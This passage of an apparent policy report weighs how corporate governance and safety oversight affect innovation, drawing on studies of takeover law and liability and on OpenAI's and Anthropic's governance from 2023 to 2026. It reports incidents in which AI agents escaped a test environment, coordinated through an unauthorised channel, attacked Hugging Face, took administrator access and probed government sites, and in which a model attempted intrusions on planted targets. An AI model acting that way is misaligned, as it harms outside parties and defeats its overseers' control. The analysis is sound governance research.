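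The French study is also an imperfect test of the Porter hypothesis. All the duties begin at the same firm size, so nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from the health and safety committee rather than the works council or the union representative. Evidence on other labour rules conflicts too. Aghion and colleagues cite Griffith and Macartney, who compared subsidiaries of multinational companies and found that laws restricting dismissal reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

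Frontier AI developers are far above any threshold like this, so they would have no reason to stay small, but smaller developers might have one. If a law applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, some developers would probably stay just below that amount. The developers furthest ahead would then face less competition, even if their own research did not slow.

### Redirected research and lost research

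A French company has the same duties no matter how safe its workplace is, and it can avoid them only by staying small. But a doctor whose liability is not capped lowers her expected costs whenever she adopts a safer tool. Oversight is therefore more likely to redirect invention when making a product safer also reduces the cost of oversight.

A safety committee at an AI developer could give the developer a reason to improve its safety testing, depending on whether test results affect the committee's decisions. Suppose the committee delays every new model by six months, whatever the tests show. A better method of testing for dangerous abilities would then save the developer no time. If good evidence could shorten the delay to two months, the same method would be worth four months of revenue on each model, and the developer would have a reason to pay for inventing it. The committee would need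 to tell researchers in advance what evidence it would accept, because they cannot work toward a standard they don't know.

This works only if researchers can make the model safer, or at least show that it is safe. If they can't, the developer has to wait or give up the project, however reasonable the committee is. The loss would then resemble the loss of implant patents, though it would be justified if the model was too dangerous.

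Redirecting research toward safety could also slow capability progress. A patent for a safer device counts the same as one for a more powerful device, so patent counts can rise while work on performance falls. Demand for safer medical devices could draw in new inventors, including doctors, but an AI developer has a limited number of experienced researchers and limited computing in any one year. More safety research would probably leave less of both for improving its models' abilities. The slowdown would be smaller when the same research improves both safety and capability, such as research that makes models follow instructions more reliably.

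## OpenAI: the 2023 board crisis and the safety committee

None of these natural experiments involved a company that trains frontier AI models. The best available evidence on such companies is the history of individual developers, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's board once dismissed the chief executive, a board committee has asked for delays to new models, and managers have themselves paused training. Only some of these actions slowed research or training.

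### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board controlled that company and owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Investors could not vote to overrule the directors.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

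Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They had money at stake as well as loyalties, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

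The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the board had held firm, the move might have delayed the researchers by some months, but they would then have continued the same work at a company where the nonprofit had no say. Dismissing Altman could therefore have ended the board's influence over the technology without making it safer. A board in this position needs its staff to accept its reasons, but OpenAI's board had barely explained why it dismissed him.

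It is also doubtful that the dismissal was an act of safety oversight. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that they resulted from a loss of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account partly fits this conclusion, since a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what it is told about it. But the directors did not stop or delay any model, so the crisis provides little evidence about whether safety oversight slows progress. It is better evidence that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive can be nearly unusable when the staff can leave together.

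### A committee that can delay a release

In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee of four directors, including Altman, that could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, the company made it an independent oversight committee, and Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), managers would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

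The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI recapitalised. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of its shares. The Foundation also holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on 20 conditions, five of which directly concern safety oversight. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, checked what was publicly known about each of the five.

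| Condition | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | In the company's charter, but the critics doubt that the company follows it |
| The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release | The committee had formally requested two delays |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings | Kolter holds this position |
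| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | OpenAI had not named one |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |

The first condition is stricter than the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation. OpenAI also made its commitments to public officials, so shareholders are not the only ones who can enforce them.

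*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release. But in May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back. That may be because the requests were reasonable, or because the committee asked only for what managers would accept. Outsiders cannot tell, because they don't know which models it delayed or for how long.

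It is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run. It oversees safety in both development and release, but OpenAI has been clearest about the committee's power over releases. According to Not For Private Gain, the contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on "safety and security" is not public. If the right covers only releases, the committee can protect customers but cannot prevent an accident inside the laboratory.

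Its independence is limited too. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026, including every member of the committee except Kolter. The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so a delay that lowers the company's value also reduces how much the Foundation can give away. The committee's members are part-time, and heavy monitoring duties seem to leave directors of ordinary companies less time for other work.

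A stock market listing would add outside shareholders at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner. If the Foundation keeps its special shares, the new shareholders will not be able to replace the directors. They could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for OpenAI to raise money for computing.

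### Delays to finished models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of safety tests and other preparation. This delayed the release but did not slow the research. Safety testing accounted for only part of the delay, since the company also needed time to turn the model into a product. Microsoft was already using a version of it in Bing in February 2023.

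In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, so that OpenAI could do more safety tests. He had planned to release it the following week, but it came out on August 5, so the tests delayed it by about three weeks. Again, the delay affected only the release. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers after launch, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model.

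### A fifth of the computing

A company can also slow its own progress by giving safety research computing that it could have used to train stronger models. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. The team studied how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under control. Keeping the promise would have slowed capability research and training somewhat, but not by a fifth for long. If OpenAI's computing supply later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

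OpenAI seems not to have kept the promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and never gave it anything close to a fifth. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team less than ten days before it announced the safety committee (Fortune, 2024). Most of the potential slowdown in capability progress and most of the promised safety research therefore probably never happened.

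The pledge was weak because no outside body could enforce it. The team relied for its processors on the same managers who allocated them to products, and it could not delay a release if it did not get its share. A committee that controls releases could, in principle, make its approval depend on such a pledge being kept.

### The training pauses of 2026

Until 2026, most of OpenAI's documented delays were to releases. That changed after the company disclosed in July that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated computing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

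According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI's systems for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and the company took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs.

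OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage, a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also stopped some experiments in which models could run code or reach the internet, then let them resume one by one under stricter controls.

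A second concern was Astra, a forthcoming model that seemed able to find and exploit unknown security flaws with little human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber risks. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began when the company disclosed the attack on July 21, it lasted more than five weeks.

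Part of that wait may have been avoidable. OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for a model with critical cyber abilities but did not specify them, so the company had to design them while the run was on hold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that vague commitments are common in these frameworks. A developer that builds the safeguards in advance can meet the same standard with a shorter delay.

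OpenAI paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company set no end date and said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

| Episode | Length | What slowed |
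|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About seven months | Release |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | About three weeks | Release |
| The committee's two formal requests, by May 2026 | Not public | Release |
| Pause after the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Two weeks | Training and some research |
| Largest reinforcement learning run, 2026 | Until August 28 | Training |
| September 2026 pause | Open-ended when announced | Training |

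The new monitoring will use extra computing for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers, so the same budget pays for about 17% less of this work. But this is closer to a one-off delay than to permanently slower progress. If a developer's computing doubles every year, it makes up a 20% overhead in about three months and then grows at the same rate as before, three months behind where it would have been.

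A two-week pause, by comparison, reduces a year's reinforcement learning by about 4%. Monitoring all of that training could therefore use more computing than would be lost to four such pauses a year. On computing alone, monitoring would be worthwhile only if it prevented frequent or much longer pauses. The better argument for monitoring is that it might stop an attack on somebody else's systems.

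### What would have happened without the pauses

Nobody can calculate how much progress OpenAI lost, because that would require knowing how good its models would have become without the pauses. No other company is a suitable comparison, because models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems that summer, and each developer watches what the others do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that during OpenAI's August slowdown, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. If Anthropic had then moved ahead, either OpenAI's pause or better research at Anthropic could have been the cause.

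A simple before-and-after comparison would also be misleading, because OpenAI gave rapid progress in its own research as one reason for slowing down. Companies that pause may therefore be the ones whose models are improving fastest, just as companies that adopt takeover defences may be the ones expecting a bid. Astra was more capable and better behaved than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, Sol tried to break into planted targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. So a company can slow down and still produce a much better model, but most of Astra's ability may have come from work done before the pause.

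Safety oversight did not cause all of the lost time. Agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems, and any company would have had to stop some work to repair them. It is also unclear whether the safety committee made a difference. OpenAI did not mention it when describing the August measures, and managers under pressure from lawmakers might have paused without a committee.

OpenAI may also overstate the cost. It wants rival developers to accept the same restrictions, so it has a reason to emphasise how much it loses by acting alone.

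### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

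A developer that pauses alone loses time and may also lose customers to rivals. If a shared limit stopped all developers at the same point, they would lose time but keep their positions relative to each other. A limit that actually held developers back would still slow capability progress, as intended.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Developers often use its logarithm, called the pretraining loss, and lower values of either measure are better.

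Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples, which use Anthropic's internal score of overall ability.

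| OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also get around the limit by changing their training to raise the loss without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

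These objections suggest that a limit based only on loss would slow progress less and provide less safety than it appears to, because developers could keep improving their models by other means. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan wants those to include a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

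Adding these measures would catch a model like o3, but perhaps only after it had been trained. Developers can usually forecast pretraining loss before a large run, so a limit on loss could stop the run before they spend the money. They may not learn how capable a model is after reinforcement learning until they have trained it, when a dangerous model would already exist on their servers.

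## Anthropic: an outside trust, founder votes and a stock market listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It differs from OpenAI in who chooses the directors. Outside trustees who own no shares elect most of them, and the founders hold a majority of the votes for the rest. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who could say no if safety and profit conflicted, which depends on the voting rules.

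### Who elects the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to the final prospectus (Form 424B4) as described in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three, but a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of that vote.

| Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
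| Seven founders (Class F) | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three | None from this share, but they also own Class A shares |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Almost none | Yes |
| Staff other than the founders (Class E) | A few matters, including some disputes over one director | None from these shares |

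The trustees "hold no equity" and do not share in profits, according to Anthropic. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth place was vacant when Anthropic listed. The trustees choose new trustees and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

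The founders vote their special share as a group, so any four of the seven can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

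Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce each founder's loss to about $400 million.

### Protection from shareholders but not from bills

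According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Even someone who bought every Class A share on the market could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Studies of other dual-class companies give little reason to expect this protection to make Anthropic less inventive.

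Benefit corporation status adds some protection when a buyer offers a high price. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's generous offer merely because they distrusted him. He says a public benefit charter tries to avoid that situation. Such a charter gives firmer protection than a constituency statute would.

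None of these rules protects the company from its creditors. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. That is about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic paused training, it would still owe the money, although it could use some of the idle processors to serve customers.

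The listing makes a pause easier to afford, at least for now. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, enough to cover 20 months of payments at that rate. Some of its suppliers bought shares without general votes. Their contracts do give them influence over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, but Zinner notes that this is not evidence that any supplier has used that influence to apply pressure.

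### What the trust can do

Trustees have no financial reason to dislike a quarter with poor results, but their power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous training run, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to give managers new orders, and the run might finish first. The trust is therefore better placed to influence how cautious the company is in general than to stop a particular experiment.

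The trustees' expertise also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that overseers who understand research are less likely to discourage it needlessly. Trustees who cannot judge a test result themselves would have to rely on the company's staff or outside evaluators.

The trust does not have full control over its four board seats. One of them is a "designated" seat. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

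The designated director could break a tie, since the trust freely chooses three directors and the founders choose three. If the founders wanted to release a model and the trust wanted a board that would stop it, the trust could replace its three directors at once. But if the designated director sided with the founders, the trust would need the committee or the staff to accept a replacement. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

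OpenAI's 2023 crisis showed that staff can defeat a board without a formal vote by threatening to leave. Anthropic's rule at least lets the trust find out whether it has staff support before employees start resigning. Employees also know more about the models than the trustees do. But many employees presumably own ordinary shares, so they would have a financial stake in a vote on a costly safety decision.

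Vacancies can weaken the trust too. In October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty, so directors it had chosen held only three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force at the time. If that rule survived the listing, an empty trust seat would give Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a founder, the deciding vote in a tie. The trust can prevent this by filling its seats promptly.

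### Whether investors can remove the trust

Shareholders have always had a way to override the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's lawyers, explained that an override would require a supermajority and that the required share would rise over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the details were secret and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

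Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this override a "kill switch" and see a good reason for it. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. An AI safety trust could fail in the same way if, for example, it stopped a careful developer for a poor reason and that developer's customers moved to a careless one.

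Since the listing, the switch has been very hard to use. According to 凤凰网, 85% of ordinary shareholders must vote to end the trust. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, so if every share counts and they vote to keep the trust, holders of about 94% of the other shares would have to vote to end it. Even with the founders' support, investors would need about 83% of the rest. Shareholders are therefore less of a threat to the trust than the 2023 critics supposed, but there is also little protection against the kind of failure that Fried and Reiter describe. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, so it may contain other ways to limit the trust.

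Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's influence, notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of the board. Outsiders have not yet seen the trust use that majority to overrule managers. The trust may be too weak to do so, or managers may consult the trustees early enough to avoid a confrontation. Either way, Anthropic's rapid growth is weak evidence of how much the trust would slow the company if it started blocking managers' decisions.

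### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) that its directors do not serve shareholders alone, and warned that Class A holders generally could not change the result of any vote. Buyers therefore accepted that the board might choose a less profitable course and that they could not vote it out for doing so.

Disclosures like these make caution legally safer. If Anthropic delayed a model and its share price fell, shareholders would find it harder to argue that the company had misled them about its priorities. The State of AI adds that risk warnings in a prospectus state, under legal liability, what managers believe could go wrong. The company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" therefore deserves more weight than the same words in an interview.

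Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would slow its frontier development only if the whole industry did the same. He also reports that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan will find it difficult to hold back the research that speeds up its progress.

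Before the listing, Axios suggested that benefit corporation status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors still bought about $81 billion of shares in the public offering, and the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, 7% above the offer price. The structure therefore did not prevent Anthropic from raising that much, but it may have lowered the share price. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for with ordinary voting rights.

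### A promise to pause, and its removal

The trust can act only through directors, but Anthropic once had a rule meant to stop work directly. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a binding commitment in that version to pause development if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe.

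A promise like this can give a company a reason to do safety research early, but only if the company expects to keep it. Suppose a developer expects to reach a dangerous level of capability in twelve months and needs fifteen months to build the safeguards. It will have to pause for three months if it starts building them now, or nine if it waits six months to start.

Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It now publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out goals it chooses and grades its own progress on. Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, this could lead to "a world that is less safe".

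In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic who read the policy closely calls this argument an excuse and objects that the new policy contains no step that must block an unsafe release. On the critic's reading, Anthropic still commits to holding back when it leads the field. When it doesn't lead, it plans to match competitors' strong safety measures, but if it can't do so after considerable effort, it won't let that delay it.

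Under such a rule, a pause can last only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead and needed five months to build a safeguard, it could resume three months before the safeguard was ready. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic little relative to rivals, but it would also provide little safety in a close race.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would continue and are less careful. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and a company with a lot of revenue to protect has a strong motive to believe it. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise. By mid-2026, it was worth close to $1 trillion.

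The company and its critics largely agree that competition explains the change, but they disagree about whether that justifies it. The revision is decent evidence that Anthropic's managers expected pausing alone to hurt the company. It doesn't show how much, and it is unclear whether the 2023 promise slowed the company's work. The trust did not prevent the revision, although it may have agreed with it.

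### One model in two versions

Anthropic has continued to restrict who can use its models. On November 9, 2026, it released two versions of the same model. Any customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

This restriction affects sales much more than capability progress, because the underlying model is the same and Anthropic's researchers do not have to build a weaker one for the public. Some customers will get refusals or have to apply for access, and a few may go to a competitor. The restriction also lets the company sell the model to ordinary users before it is safe to give everyone its full abilities.

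Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Fable 5.2 first in November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The ranking shows that a developer can put strong safeguards on a general release and still lead the field, but it doesn't show that oversight has no effect on progress. Anthropic might have led by more without oversight, and its talent and computing power could have made up for a real slowdown. It is also easier for a company to be careful when it is already ahead.

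In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. The company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it was not slowing development broadly. OpenAI's research also continued when it delayed finished models.

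### The dispute with the defence department

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, blacklisted the company, and Anthropic sued. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reported around mid-2026 that a federal judge had let the blacklisting stand.

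This is clear outside evidence that a limit on use can make a developer lose business. It is much less clear that such a limit slows capability progress, because refusing a customer doesn't stop any research. Lost revenue could eventually mean less computing, but by Anthropic's own figures, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. Losing military work evidently didn't stop the company's growth, though it might have grown faster with that work.

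The dispute also shows a limit of the company's structure. Extra votes protect the founders from shareholders who object to a costly principle, but not from a government that is both a customer and a regulator.

### Whether safety attracts customers and staff

Caution could bring in enough revenue to cover its cost if it attracted customers. Anthropic reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, more than twelve times as many as a year before. These figures do not show why the customers came. A bank might choose Claude because it trusts Anthropic's safety work, or because Claude writes better code. To separate these reasons, researchers would need to see how customers choose between models of similar ability and price whose developers have different safety records.

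Some precautions seem to put customers off. Revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which is fast but well below the average of about 86% a quarter needed to grow twelvefold in a year. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter, along with customers' dislike of several other Claude models. Keeping customers' data can help a company detect misuse, so a safety precaution may have caused part of the slowdown. In an Associated Press interview, Cornell professor Sarah Kreps asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their guardrails as they face more competition, including from open Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

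There is even less evidence about staff. The State of AI describes Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and later resigned. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. One person's account can't show how many researchers the reputation attracts, but it suggests that a developer that recruits people by promising caution may lose some of them when it becomes less cautious, and those researchers may be hard to replace.

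## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they apply to AI developers

The table compares the cases. A dash means that it gives no estimate for that outcome.

| What changed | Who was protected or watched | R&D | Patents | Citations or breakthroughs | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business combination laws, 1985–91 | Managers protected from takeovers | Unclear | Fewer, but not after controls for other laws | Fewer citations, with the same problem | Weak |
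| Poison pill laws | Managers protected from takeovers | — | Fewer | Fewer citations | Weak |
| Close votes against takeover defences, 1997–2006 | Managers exposed to takeovers | — | −47% in the first year | Citations per patent −15% in later years | Weak: no effect in the closest votes |
| Massachusetts staggered boards, 1990 | Directors and managers protected from takeovers | +9%, including capital spending | +10% | Citation-weighted patents +33% | Moderate: 57 companies in one state |
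| Majority voting laws, 2006–13 | Directors exposed to shareholder votes | −0.2% of assets | −7% | Exploratory patents −5% | Moderate |
| Universal demand laws, 1989–2005 | Directors protected from lawsuits | +1% of assets | No clear change | Highly cited patents +3% to +4% | Weak: lawsuits may not have fallen |
| Constituency statutes, from 1983 | Directors free to consider other groups | — | +6% | Citations per patent +6% | Weak |
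| Independent-majority rules, from 2002 | Managers watched for shareholders | No change | +20% to +30% | No clear change in highly cited patents | Moderate |
| Audits of internal controls | Managers watched for investors | Studies conflict | Fewer | Fewer citations | Moderate |
| Stock market listings, 1985–2003 | Managers watched by new shareholders | — | No change | Citations per patent −40% | Fairly strong |
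| Hedge fund campaigns, 1994–2007 | Managers watched by activist funds | Lower | More | More citations per patent | Weak to moderate: funds chose their targets |
| Second share class, 1971–2022 | Founders protected from shareholders | — | More companies with cited patents | No clear change at companies that already had them | Weak |
| Caps on malpractice damages, 1985–2005 | Doctors protected from patients' claims | — | Medical devices −14% | No clear change in the top fifth | Moderate |
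| Lawsuits against implant suppliers, after 1990 | Suppliers exposed to patients' claims | — | Implants −36% | Highly cited patents also fell | Fairly strong |
| Random safety inspections, 1996–2006 | Employers watched for workers | — | — | — | Fairly strong, but for injuries only |
| Safety governance at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023–26 | Managers watched for the public | — | — | — | No comparison group |

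Patent counts are a poor guide to breakthroughs, as the rows on stock market listings and independent boards show.

Most of the rows concern shareholders. In the cases on Massachusetts, majority voting and stock market listings, companies did better research when shareholders had less power over company leaders. The rows on audits and independent boards are harder to interpret.

The last four rows are closest to safety oversight because they concern harm to people other than shareholders. Only the two on liability measure invention, and their results are opposite because doctors could buy safer tools, while suppliers could only leave the market.

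### Different threats and different inputs

Most frontier AI developers face little threat of a hostile takeover, because founders, a parent company or a foundation can refuse a buyer. Google and Facebook both went public with dual-class shares, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018). More protection from takeovers would probably change little at such companies. Karpoff and Wittry found that state anti-takeover laws had no significant effect on any of seven financial outcomes at companies that already had their own takeover defences.

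The more immediate threats are that researchers will leave and investors will stop supplying money. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in five days. Investors' patience matters too. Chemmanur and Tian cite research by Tian and Wang, who found that newly listed companies were more innovative if their venture capital investors had been more tolerant of failure.

But an investor who tolerates a failed experiment may still object when a company holds back a model that works. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that investors in AI developers are betting on speed.

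Protecting managers helped most in competitive industries, so fear is probably a bigger problem than laziness at an AI developer, and overseers should avoid adding needlessly to that fear. But competition also makes any delay more damaging. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest developers said progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

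How long a leader can stop without being caught depends on the size of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of pauses in AI development, assumes that a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The figure is therefore not evidence about real companies. If it is roughly right, and catch-up time is proportional to the lead, a developer one month ahead could stop for about two months before being caught. A clear leader could then have taken OpenAI's two-week pause and stayed ahead, but a company only a few days ahead could not.

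AI developers also depend on computing power far more than the companies in the patent studies did. A few training runs use a large share of it, so an overseer's decision about one run can stop much more work than a decision about one project in an ordinary laboratory.

Finally, AI developers rarely patent their main advances. Researchers can use test scores instead, but these measure how capable a model is, not how exploratory the research behind it was. A developer that dropped its riskiest projects might keep improving its scores for years by refining what it already had. Test scores are therefore worst at detecting a decline in exploration, which is the effect the finance studies measure best.

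### How oversight could slow progress

Delaying the release of a finished model should slow capability progress the least, because research can continue during the delay. Research continued at OpenAI before the release of GPT-4, and apparently at medical device companies during lawsuits.

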